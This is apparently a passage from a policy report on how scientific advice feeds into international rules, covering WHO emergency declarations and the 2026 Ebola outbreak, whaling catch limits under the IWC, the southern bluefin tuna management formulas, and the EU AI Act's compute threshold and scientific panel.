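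The new level adds few duties under the Regulations themselves but is meant to matter more under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty the Assembly adopted in May 2025. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as donations. The agreement cannot take effect until governments settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. In May 2026 they appeared ready to give themselves another year to do so, according to The Straits Times' *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our ‘dangerous’ times* (2026). If the agreement takes effect, a single official's determination will have large financial consequences, and companies and governments will have more reason to lobby him and his advisers.

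The amendments also require the Director-General to send all parties the evidence behind his recommendations and the committee's composition, as well as its views.

Changes to the Regulations bind every party that does not opt out in time. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gave most governments until 19 July 2025 to reject the changes, which took effect on 19 September 2025. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

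Seven of the eleven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have objected for political reasons, mainly because they saw the amendments as interfering with national sovereignty. Five of the eleven belong to the European Union, even though the Council of the European Union (2025) had invited member states to accept the amendments without reservations in areas where the EU has common rules.

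An earlier reform contributed to the rejections. In 2022 governments had cut the period for opting out from 18 months to ten so that future amendments would take effect sooner. Governments whose parliaments could not finish in ten months had little choice but to reject. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had refused the 2022 change, so the longer periods still applied to them and the 2024 amendments were due to take effect for them on 19 September 2026. The shorter period brought the amendments into force a year earlier for most parties, but it also left different versions of the Regulations in force for different countries.

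### Ebola in 2026: declaring before the committee met

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over an outbreak of Ebola disease in the DRC and Uganda without first convening a committee. Anderson (2026), in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat*, reports that no Director-General had done so before. The Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the Ebola virus, caused the outbreak, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment.

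WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives Tedros's reasons under each part of the definition, as Mullen and colleagues had wanted committees to do. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri and two in Kampala, Uganda. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak, and the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other. Tedros decided the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency.

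The Director-General's legal position was defensible but open to challenge. He relied on a paragraph of Article 12 under which he seeks the committee's views on recommendations once he and the affected governments agree that an emergency exists. Another paragraph of the same article requires him to consider the committee's advice when determining whether there is an emergency, and on 17 May the committee had not yet given any. It met two days later and agreed with him, so nobody had to resolve the conflict between the two paragraphs.

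The speed contrasts with 2018, when the committee first met eleven weeks after the DRC had announced its outbreak. Even so, the alarm came late, because a faster decision in Geneva cannot make up for time lost before an outbreak is detected. WHO officials thought the virus had been spreading for a couple of months, Anderson reports. The usual tests in the region were designed for a different Ebola virus and missed this one, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa.

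The declaration did not prevent travel bans either. On 17 May WHO advised countries not to close their borders and called such measures unscientific, but by 20 May the United States had barred citizens of the DRC, Uganda and Sudan. The temporary recommendations WHO issued on 22 May, after the committee had met, were milder, saying only that WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time" (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). WHO also asked governments to report every quarter on how they were carrying out the recommendations, which partly fills the gap in monitoring, although the request is not binding.

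The committee met again on 18 August and advised that the emergency should continue but was still not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By then Uganda had gone a month without a new case, while the epidemic in the DRC was growing quickly. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus had also reached Kenya and Nigeria. The committee met a third time that day, and on 18 November Tedros again followed its advice and kept the emergency in force. WHO (2026) published updated recommendations on 27 November that called for better security and faster research.

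Tedros has gone against a committee's majority once and ahead of a committee once, and both times he declared an emergency. No Director-General has refused to declare one after a committee advised it. After the criticism of January 2020, a Director-General probably has more to fear from declaring too late than from declaring wrongly. But a future Director-General under pressure from an affected government or a large donor could use the same discretion to avoid declaring an emergency. Article 49 requires the committee's views to be published when an emergency is declared or ended, but does not clearly require this when the Director-General decides not to declare one.

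## The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee

Under the 1946 whaling convention, changes to the catch rules "shall be based on scientific findings". This gives the whaling scientists a stronger formal position than WHO's emergency committee, whose advice the Director-General only has to consider. But the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which the member governments vote, has never set a commercial catch limit with the method that its Scientific Committee spent eight years developing and recommended unanimously.

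### How governments change the Schedule

The convention's annex, called the Schedule, contains the catch limits, hunting seasons, protected species and closed waters. Each government has one vote, and an amendment needs three quarters of the votes cast, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946). The amendment takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies the governments. A government that objects within that time is not bound until it withdraws its objection. One objection delays the amendment for every government by another 90 days, so that the others can reconsider once they know a competitor will be exempt.

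The convention does not mention a Scientific Committee, and Article V does not specify who judges whether an amendment rests on scientific findings. The Commission created the committee under its general power to set up committees. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), the committee has up to 200 members, and governments nominate many of them.

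Article V also requires amendments to provide for the "optimum utilization" of whales and to take account of the whaling industry and its customers. The drafters evidently assumed that whaling would continue, and they gave governments no obvious basis for seeking to end it even when whales are plentiful.

A government that dislikes the rules has two further options. Article VIII lets it issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, on whatever conditions it chooses. Article XI lets it leave the convention on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January of that year.

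### Antarctic quotas in the 1960s

The Commission originally set a single Antarctic catch limit, measured in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Crews could fill the quota with any mixture, so they kept killing the rarest species whenever they found them. The Scientific Committee repeatedly asked for a separate limit for each species.

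In 1960 the Commission recruited a few specialists from countries without Antarctic fleets to estimate how many whales were left. They reported in 1963 that blue and humpback whales needed complete protection and that the fin whale catch had to fall steeply. The Commission set a limit of 10,000 units for the next season. The specialists predicted that the fleets would find only about 8,500 units, and the actual catch was slightly lower. In 1964 the governments could not agree on a limit in the Commission, and the whaling countries settled on 8,000 units among themselves. The Commission cut the limit to 4,500 units at a special meeting in 1965.

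None of these governments wanted to end whaling. FAO notes that in that decade governments agreed on biological sustainability as a universal aim of management. They still set quotas above the scientific advice, most likely because leaving their fleets idle would have been expensive.

### The 1975 formula

From 1975 the Commission tried to take the bargaining out of quotas by writing a formula into the Schedule. It depends on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year, and on the stock size that produces this yield. Under the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018), which still contains the formula, the committee's advice places each stock in one of three classes:

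- Initial management stocks are more than 20% above the best size, and whalers may reduce them towards it.
- Sustained management stocks are between 10% below the best size and 20% above it. At or above the best size, the catch may be up to 90% of the maximum sustainable yield. Below it, the permitted catch falls by a tenth for every 1% that the stock is short.
- Protection stocks are more than 10% below the best size, and commercial whalers may not hunt them.

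Suppose a stock produces its maximum yield of 1,200 whales a year when it numbers 60,000. At 60,000, the catch limit is 90% of 1,200, or 1,080 whales. At 57,000, 5% lower, the limit halves to 540, and at 54,000 it reaches zero. A 10% error in the count can therefore change the limit from a full quota to zero, and surveys of whales at sea often have larger errors. Scientists knew even less about the maximum yield itself.

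Under the formula, the committee's classification had immediate legal consequences, and members could argue for the class they preferred because the data were inconclusive. The Animal Welfare Institute (1980), a campaign group, called the procedure a great step forward in theory but complained about the committee's political make-up and the shortage of hard data.

According to the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1998* (1998), the Commission accepted in 1992 that the formula was deficient, and in 1996 it told the committee to stop spending time on the classes. The classes still remained the legal basis for classifying stocks.

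### The 1982 moratorium

Between 1972 and 1982, governments proposed a moratorium on commercial whaling 29 times. Early in that period, the Scientific Committee agreed by consensus that it could not justify a blanket ban on scientific grounds. The Commission adopted one anyway in July 1982, by 25 votes to seven with five abstentions. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast.

The new paragraph set catch limits for all commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season. Its supporters could argue that the committee's inability to calculate safe limits was itself a scientific finding. That argument is good for stocks that nobody had surveyed properly, but weaker for closing every hunt at once.

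The paragraph also required the Commission to keep the ban under review, based on the best scientific advice, and to consider other limits by 1990. But it set no end date for the ban, so the limits stay at zero until three quarters of the governments voting agree to replace them. This voting rule had protected the whaling countries before 1982, but it now helps keep the ban in place. The requirement to act on scientific findings applies only to amendments, so governments need no scientific reason to leave the limits at zero.

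Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium in time. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan withdrew its own in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway's and Russia's objections still stand. Iceland left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium. Eighteen governments objected to that reservation.

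### How the catch limit algorithm works

After the 1982 vote, the committee began developing a method that would be safe even with poor data. It tested competing procedures on simulated whale populations, where the scientists knew the true numbers and could introduce errors into the surveys and catch records. In 1991 it chose a procedure proposed by Justin Cooke as the core of the Revised Management Procedure, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*. Fisheries scientists later used simulation the same way to develop a formula for southern bluefin tuna.

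The core is called the catch limit algorithm. It takes two kinds of data, the history of catches from the stock and the survey estimates of its size, each with a measure of its precision. It does not need a separate estimate of the maximum yield. For any assumed state of the stock, the limit comes from one equation:

catch limit = 3 × growth rate × (share of original size − 0.54) × current size

The original size is the number of whales before hunting began, and the growth rate measures how fast the stock can replace its losses. If a stock is at or below 54% of its original size, the catch limit is zero. Here are the results for an invented stock with an original size of 100,000 whales and a growth rate of 2%.

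| Current size | Share of original size | Catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 60,000 | 60% | 216 |
| 70,000 | 70% | 672 |
| 80,000 | 80% | 1,248 |
| 90,000 | 90% | 1,944 |

Nobody knows a whale population's true size or growth rate, so the algorithm calculates a catch limit for many combinations of the two and weights each combination by how well it fits the data. It then sets the limit below the middle of the resulting range, at about the 41st percentile in the version the Commission preferred.

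A simplified example shows how uncertainty lowers the catch. Suppose a rough survey gives a best estimate of 70,000 whales, but the five sizes in the table are equally plausible. If the rule takes the second-lowest of the five limits, a stand-in for the real percentile, whalers may kill 216 whales. Now suppose a better survey gives the same best estimate but narrows the plausible sizes to 66,000, 68,000, 70,000, 72,000 and 74,000. The second-lowest limit rises to 571, more than two and a half times as many whales, because the survey was more precise.

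The algorithm reverses the usual incentive in a dispute about data. Whaling governments could use uncertainty to resist cuts under the blue whale unit. A government that wants a larger quota under the algorithm has to pay for better surveys, and the procedure phases out the catch if the surveys stop.

The method still requires people to choose how many whales they want in the sea, which science cannot decide for them. Programmers adjust the algorithm so that, in simulations, a typical stock ends up at a chosen share of its natural level after 100 years. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006) list the standard settings as 60%, 66% and 72%. The Commission chose 72%, which allows smaller catches than 60% would.

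### The refusal of 1993

The committee, which then had about 100 members, recommended the procedure unanimously, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its May 1993 meeting in Kyoto. The committee's chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned from the post but remained a member. *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, in The Independent, quotes his resignation letter, in which he asked what the committee was for if governments treated its unanimous recommendations "with contempt". He told the newspaper that the Commission's reasons were political and had nothing to do with science.

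Days after the meeting, the responsible British minister openly told Parliament that keeping the moratorium had been the "prime purpose" of Britain and its allies, according to Hansard (1993). He added that Britain's preconditions for considering an end to the ban were still unmet. In a letter the newspaper printed as *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader asked whether Hammond expected a minority intent on whaling to dominate the Commission. The reader also pointed out that nobody outside the committee had yet confirmed its simulations.

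The letter makes a fair point about majorities but does not address Hammond's main argument that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Governments would still have had to agree on humane killing methods and on who would check the catches. A government could have accepted the formula and still voted against whaling.

In January 1994, NOAA's *Report of Independent Scientific Peer Review of the Catch Limit Algorithm* (1994) announced that outside reviewers had finished examining the method. The Commission endorsed the procedure later that year but postponed its use. Before the procedure could be used, the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) required international cooperation on surveys, arrangements to keep total catches within the limits, and adding the whole scheme to the Schedule, which takes another three-quarters vote. The Commission's *Annual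 Report 1999* (1999) confirms that the Commission would not consider limits above zero until governments had agreed on inspectors and observers, among other things.

The demand for observers had a real basis. In the 1990s, former Soviet scientists disclosed that their country's fleets had killed nearly 180,000 whales without reporting them. The algorithm uses the catch history to set limits, so false reports would distort those limits as well as hide illegal hunting. But the governments never agreed on a scheme, and in 2007 the Commission acknowledged an impasse.

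### Research whaling in court and Japan's departure

After accepting the moratorium, Japan began issuing research whaling permits under Article VIII, and its ships sold the meat. Australia challenged the Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice in 2010. The programme aimed to catch about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a season.

The court ruled against Japan in March 2014 by 12 votes to four. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims, and avoided defining science in general. Japan had not adequately explained its sample sizes. It caught far fewer whales than it had targeted, yet maintained that the research was going well, which suggested that it had not needed so many. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under that programme.

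The judgment gave expert advice some legal weight. The judges held that parties have a duty to cooperate with the Commission and its Scientific Committee, so Japan should have given due regard to requests to consider non-lethal methods. The court did not rule on whether whaling itself is acceptable. Japan announced a new Antarctic programme in 2015.

In September 2018 Japan asked the Commission to set catch limits for some species and to let a simple majority amend the Schedule. The Commission rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27, so it would have failed even under a simple-majority rule. At the same meeting, the Commission voted 40 to 27 to adopt a declaration reaffirming the importance of the moratorium, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018).

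Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next month, but it still uses the committee's method to calculate catch limits. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, describes limits calculated in line with the Revised Management Procedure, at the 60% setting. Norway, which hunts under its objection, also uses the algorithm for minke whales.

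### Subsistence quotas that renew themselves

The moratorium does not cover aboriginal subsistence whaling, which Indigenous and local communities in Alaska, Greenland, the Russian Far East and St Vincent and the Grenadines practise for food. Until 2018 their quotas expired every few years, and each renewal needed a three-quarters vote, so larger disputes could delay renewals. In 2002 Japan and its allies blocked the bowhead whale quota for Alaska and Russia for several months, and in 2012 the Commission refused Greenland's quota.

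In 2018 the Commission added a renewal rule to the Schedule by 58 votes to seven, with five abstentions, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 September 2018* (2018) records. From 2026 the limits extend for six years at a time if three conditions hold:

- the Scientific Committee advises that the limits will not harm the stock
- no country that relies on the stock asks for a change based on need
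- the Commission determines that the country has met the agreed timetable and that the hunt continues as before

The rule also required the committee to have a tested formula, similar to the commercial algorithm, for each hunt. The committee had developed six by 2024.

The arrangement is close to an automatic trigger. The committee's finding replaces the vote on the numbers, but the Commission still makes the third determination, so the process remains partly political. If a condition fails, the limits do not extend, and the country presumably needs a three-quarters vote again. WWF objected in TerraDaily's *IWC vote backs aboriginal whale hunts with new quotas* that nobody had established how the Commission would deal with concerns or questions. The objection is fair because the rule does not cover, for example, a divided committee.

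The first renewal raised none of these difficulties. In September 2024 the committee advised that the current limits would not harm the stocks, and the Commission agreed by consensus that all the conditions had been met, according to the Federal Register's *Whaling Provisions; Aboriginal Subsistence Whaling Quotas* (2025).

### Did governments ignore the science?

On Hammond's reading, governments ignored science that did not suit them. If that is right, we would expect opponents of whaling to have disregarded the committee's advice on other matters too, and to have raised a new technical doubt whenever the committee answered an old one. We would also expect a committee with more authority to have got a different result.

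The other explanation is that many governments had come to think it wrong to kill whales for profit, which advice on catches could not settle. If so, we would expect them to have followed the committee's advice on hunts they accepted, but not to have changed their votes on commercial whaling when the estimates improved. We would also expect the whaling countries to have eventually stopped waiting for better science and left the commission.

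The quotas of the 1960s fit only the first reading, because every government involved wanted whaling to last. The record since 2018 fits the second reading much better. Most of the governments that want to keep the moratorium also renew the subsistence quotas on the basis of the committee's findings, and Japan left after losing a vote on whether to allow commercial whaling, rather than on how many whales could be caught.

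The 1993 refusal is harder to classify. Adopting the formula would not have lifted the ban, so a government with a purely moral objection had nothing to fear from it. Opponents of whaling probably saw that if the formula were adopted, they would lose their best public argument, that nobody could calculate a safe catch. Article V encouraged this argument because it recognises scientific findings and the needs of the industry but not a belief that whales should be left alone. Governments with that belief therefore had a reason to present it as doubt about the data. Hammond was right to object to this, even if they were entitled to the belief.

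Neither side has persuaded the other since. At the Commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial hunting. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that its supporters dropped it on the last day. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, and Norway repeated that people must in principle be able to use whales. Iceland's government has announced a bill for spring 2027 that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters. If it did, Norway would be the only member of the Commission that still hunts whales commercially.

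## Southern bluefin tuna: a catch limit set by an agreed formula

The governments that fish for southern bluefin tuna use a formula to set their total catch, which the whaling governments never agreed to do for commercial hunting. The fish is large and slow to mature, and it is expensive mainly because diners in Japan eat it raw. A 1993 treaty between Australia, Japan and New Zealand created the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), whose members cannot opt out of its catch limits. The members adopted the formula after years of deadlock, and since 2011 they have used it to set every limit, although they phased in the first increase.

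### Experimental fishing and the 1999 case

By the late 1990s all three governments accepted that the stock was at its lowest level on record, but their scientists disagreed about its prospects. Japan's scientists were more optimistic, and Japan wanted to catch more. The Commission decides by unanimous vote, so any member could block a new limit.

In 1998 Japan began an experimental fishing programme on top of its quota. It argued that the extra catch would allow a more reliable estimate of how far the stock could recover, without threatening it further. Australia and New Zealand replied that the programme could endanger the stock and that Japan was breaking its duty to cooperate under the law of the sea. In July 1999 they took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

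In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), Japan told the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that the dispute was scientific rather than legal. The judges held that it also concerned points of law, but said they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence". As a precaution, they still voted 18 to four to limit annual catches to the last amounts the three countries had agreed, which were 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. Any experimental catch counted towards those limits unless the other governments consented. In August 2000 a separate arbitral tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction, so no court ruled on the substance.

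Japan had asked the judges to refer any remaining disagreements to a panel of independent scientists. The Commission soon took a similar step, appointing an outside chair for its scientific committee and an advisory panel of scientists from outside the member delegations. The panel takes part in the committee's discussions and questions the papers that national scientists submit. In 2025, it asked how a missing year of data affected the formula and learned that nobody had evaluated this. Outside scientists could make the discussion fairer, but they could not fill gaps in what was known about the stock.

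### Agreeing on a rule instead of an assessment

A management procedure is a rule, agreed in advance, for calculating the catch limit from the data. The CCSBT's scientists developed theirs between 2002 and 2011.

1. The members choose a goal, such as a stock size to reach by a certain year and the probability of reaching it.
2. Scientists build a set of computer models that covers the plausible states of the stock, from bad to good.
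3. They try out candidate formulas on all the models, as the whaling scientists did with their algorithm, and look for one that works reasonably well whichever model is right.
4. The members adopt one formula, together with the data it uses and the largest change it may make.
5. The scientific committee runs the formula every three years and reports the result to the Commission.

Previously, scientists had to agree on one account of the stock before governments could agree on a catch. With a set of models, optimists and pessimists can both have their views included and accept the same formula. The committee also fully assesses the stock every three years, but only to check progress. CCSBT rules out using the assessment to run the formula or recommend a limit, so a delegation cannot raise the quota by winning an argument about the assessment.

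The first formula, the Bali Procedure of 2011, had two inputs. ASBTIA, the Australian tuna industry's association, lists them as an Australian aerial survey and the catch rate of Japan's longline fleet, whose boats set long lines of baited hooks. The spawning stock was then between 3% and 7% of its original size. The members tuned the formula to give a 70% chance of rebuilding the stock to 20% by 2035. Each change to the catch limit had to be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes.

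Under CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011), the Commission "shall set" the limit based on the formula's output, unless it decides otherwise because of information the formula leaves out. This comes close to an automatic trigger, though the Commission still has to adopt the figure. Because departing from the output needs a separate decision, the unanimity rule no longer lets a single government hold out for a different number. A government could still refuse to adopt the output, but it would be breaking a rule it had voted for.

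### The Cape Town Procedure, step by step

The aerial survey ended in 2017, which left the Bali Procedure without one of its inputs. In 2019 the members adopted a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, with a target of 30% of the original stock by 2035. The percentage now refers to the stock's reproductive output, a measure that gives older fish more weight. The new formula has three inputs:

- **Young fish.** Scientists take a tissue sample from two-year-old tuna and release them. A year later they compare the DNA with samples from the catch of three-year-olds. Few matches mean many fish. In 2017 they sampled 6,480 fish, then 11,932 from the catch, and found 67 matches. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives about 1.15 million two-year-olds.
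- **Catch rate.** This is the number of tuna that Japanese longliners catch per 1,000 hooks, adjusted statistically for where and when they fished.
- **Adults.** Scientists use DNA to find parents, offspring and half-siblings among fish sampled in Indonesia and Australia. The fewer related pairs they find, the more adults there must be.

The formula combines them in one line:

new limit = old limit × (1 + catch-rate term + adult term) × young-fish factor

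CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the figures for the 2025 run of the formula. The average number of young fish was about 1.83 million, within the range of 1 million to 2.6 million that does not change the limit, so the factor was 1. The catch-rate index averaged 1.99, about 40% above the level of 1.42 at which increases begin. The formula counts 90% of that excess, so the catch-rate term was 0.361. The adult term was 0.008. The two terms together implied a rise of 37%, or 7,633 tonnes, on the old limit of 20,647 tonnes. The cap reduced the rise to 3,000 tonnes, making the new limit 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029.

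The designers made the young-fish factor fall faster than it rises. If the average were 20% below the lower bound, the factor would cut the limit by 28%, but an average 20% above the upper bound would raise it by less than 5%. They also made the formula much less sensitive once the adult stock reaches its target, when the same catch rate would add only about 40 tonnes, which is below the minimum change.

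### Limits and stock since 2010

| Years | Catch limit, tonnes a year | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 9,449 | negotiation |
| 2012 | 10,449 | Bali Procedure, phased in |
| 2013 | 10,949 | Bali Procedure, phased in |
| 2014 | 12,449 | Bali Procedure |
| 2015–2017 | 14,647 | Bali Procedure |
| 2018–2020 | 17,647 | Bali Procedure |
| 2021–2023 | 17,647 | Cape Town Procedure |
| 2024–2026 | 20,647 | Cape Town Procedure |
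| 2027–2029 | 23,647 | Cape Town Procedure |

The members clearly departed from the formula only once, when they took the more cautious course of phasing in the 3,000 tonnes from 2012. They allowed the full amount only in the third year, and only if the formula's next result was at least as high.

The stock has grown throughout. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) puts the stock's reproductive output in 2009 at 10% of its original level, rising to 20% in the 2020 assessment and 23% in 2023. The 2026 assessment put it at 28% (range 21–37%), and CCSBT expects it to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. In October 2026 the members adopted the limit of 23,647 tonnes.

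The formula explains only part of the recovery. The stock was at its lowest in 2009, two years before the Bali Procedure, and that year the members negotiated a cut of about a fifth in the catch limit. Tuna count fully towards the breeding stock only at around ten years old, so many of the fish that contributed to the growth up to 2020 had hatched before 2011. The formula did let the members raise the limit in steps while the stock kept growing, whereas in the late 1990s they could not agree on a new limit.

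The formula has also not been tested in the hardest case, when governments must accept a cut because it requires one. Since 2011 it has only raised the limit or left it unchanged.

### Exceptional circumstances

The formula could go badly wrong if the sea changed in ways its designers had not simulated. Each year the scientific committee therefore looks for exceptional circumstances, such as a reading outside the range covered in testing, missing data, or catches above the limit. Only the committee may decide whether such circumstances exist, and it must rely on information it has reviewed at its own meeting. If it finds any, it advises on what to do and the Commission decides. The rules bar the committee from using exceptional circumstances to justify small adjustments, or "tinkering". If the risk is that the limit is too high, the formula's figure becomes a ceiling, and any change must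 meet a minimum size that depends on how serious the problem is.

National scientists still prepare much of the evidence. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025) presents Australia's evidence, and Japan's scientists submitted their own evaluation. The committee has found exceptional circumstances several times but has never advised a different limit as a result. In 2012 an aerial survey found very few young fish, but simulations had shown that the Bali Procedure could cope with several poor years, so the committee asked for more analysis instead.

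In 2025 the committee declared an exceptional circumstance because the Commission, to save money, had changed the gene-tagging programme that counts young fish. The committee asked the members to restore the programme so that the Commission would not be "operating outside of the adopted Management Procedure". A government that dislikes a formula's results would find it hard to overturn them openly, but it can vote to cut the budget for the science the formula depends on.

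In 2026 the committee considered an unusually high catch rate for 2025. It judged the risk to the stock low because the trend was upwards, and CCSBT kept the advice unchanged. But a high catch rate may reflect a faulty index rather than more fish. Japan's fleet now fishes in fewer places and months, so statisticians have to fill growing gaps in the data. In 2020 they traced one suspiciously high value to the way their models filled those gaps. The catch rate also affects the formula's result more than any other input. Without it, the 2025 run would have raised the limit by about 170 tonnes instead of 3,000.

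The cap gives some protection against error in the index. An index of about 1.64 would have been enough for the full 3,000 tonnes, so the true figure could have been 17% lower than the reported 1.99 without changing the result.

### The undeclared catches

In 2006 reviewers compared Japan's declared catches with sales in its fish markets and concluded that longliners had for about two decades been catching far more tuna than they reported. Japan disputed the scale but accepted a quota cut from 6,065 to 3,000 tonnes, starting in 2007. A parallel review questioned the weights that Australia's tuna farms reported.

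Scientists later used estimates that put the real longline catch at 2.66 times the declared figure in 1994, and at more than twice the declared figure in seven of the 17 years from 1989 to 2005. They had fitted their models to the false figures, so they had to set aside a first formula that was almost ready. Hiding fish also made the recorded catch per hook too low, but nobody knew how much of the hidden catch came from the recorded hooks. The scientists assumed a quarter, which raises the catch per hook by 44% for 1994 but only 7% for 1989, so a different assumption would have changed the trend.

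The members avoided running the formula on uncorrected figures partly by luck, because the reviews came before the first run. They have since tightened their checks, and every southern bluefin tuna caught now carries its own numbered tag. The scientists also stopped assuming that reports are honest, and tested the Cape Town Procedure on models that include illegal catches at a level above current estimates (CCSBT). This is probably the most useful lesson from the affair for any formula that depends on what the regulated parties report.

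### Why the members could agree

The formula depends on estimates of tuna numbers. Members can make these estimates in three ways, only one of which relies on commercial catch records. All the members also want to keep fishing and differ mainly over how much to take, whereas many governments in the whaling negotiations wanted no hunting at all.

Few governments have to agree, because the Commission has only eight members, counting Taiwan and the European Union. Japan and Australia together hold 71% of the catch. The formula sets only the total, and members now argue over national shares. Indonesia has pressed for a larger share, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). A growing total makes this dispute easier to manage. Under the old shares, Indonesia's allocation would rise from 1,193 to 1,366 tonnes in 2027 without any other member losing fish.

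The last condition is that governments accept the rule before they know what catch limits it will set. The members met this condition with the Cape Town Procedure, which they adopted a year before its first run. They met it less fully in 2011, when they adopted the Bali Procedure in the same resolution as its first three limits, all of which were increases.

Other tuna bodies have taken up the method, and the first result was good news there as well. In August 2026 governments agreed to set Pacific bluefin tuna quotas by formula, and the same deal raised the quota for large fish in the western and central Pacific by 25%. Even so, Mexico had blocked the plan a month earlier and agreed only after bilateral talks with Japan, Jiji Press reports in *Le quota de pêche du thon rouge du Pacifique va augmenter* (2026). Governments may be much harder to persuade when they expect a formula's first result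 to be a cut.

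## The EU AI Act's scientific panel and the updating of compute thresholds

The EU AI Act identifies the most powerful AI models by a fixed threshold, 10^25 FLOP of training computation. No formula adjusts this threshold as one adjusts the tuna quota. The Act is an EU law that applies directly in 27 states, not a treaty, but it is probably the closest existing precedent for an AI treaty because it already combines a training compute threshold with a standing panel of experts. The panel has a defined role in decisions about individual models but hardly any in decisions about the threshold.

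### What Article 51 presumes

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classifies such a model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

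The count includes more than the main training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. For each phase, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend a simple estimate:

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The main alternative to estimating from parameters and tokens is to multiply the capacity of the chips by the time they ran. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, which would still leave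 Llama above the threshold but could change the result for a model close to it.

### One model at a time: the qualified alert

The scientific panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appoints for two years. They can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to have reason to suspect either that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. On the second ground, the panel can point to a model that was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP but is as capable as models above that threshold.

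The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

1. Members draft the alert, on their own initiative if they wish. They must set out the facts and their reasons and give a contact at the company.
2. A simple majority of all members must approve it, which is 31 of 60. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or to close the alert. The period starts only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first.
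4. If it acts, it must first inform the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model itself or require changes.

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings the same duties as crossing the threshold. The Commission weighs criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

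In treaty terms, this is a duty to decide quickly. The AI Office has two weeks, while the Stockholm conference meets every two years. But the office may close an alert without telling the panel why. The regulation requires it to give reasons only when it refuses a panel request for company data.

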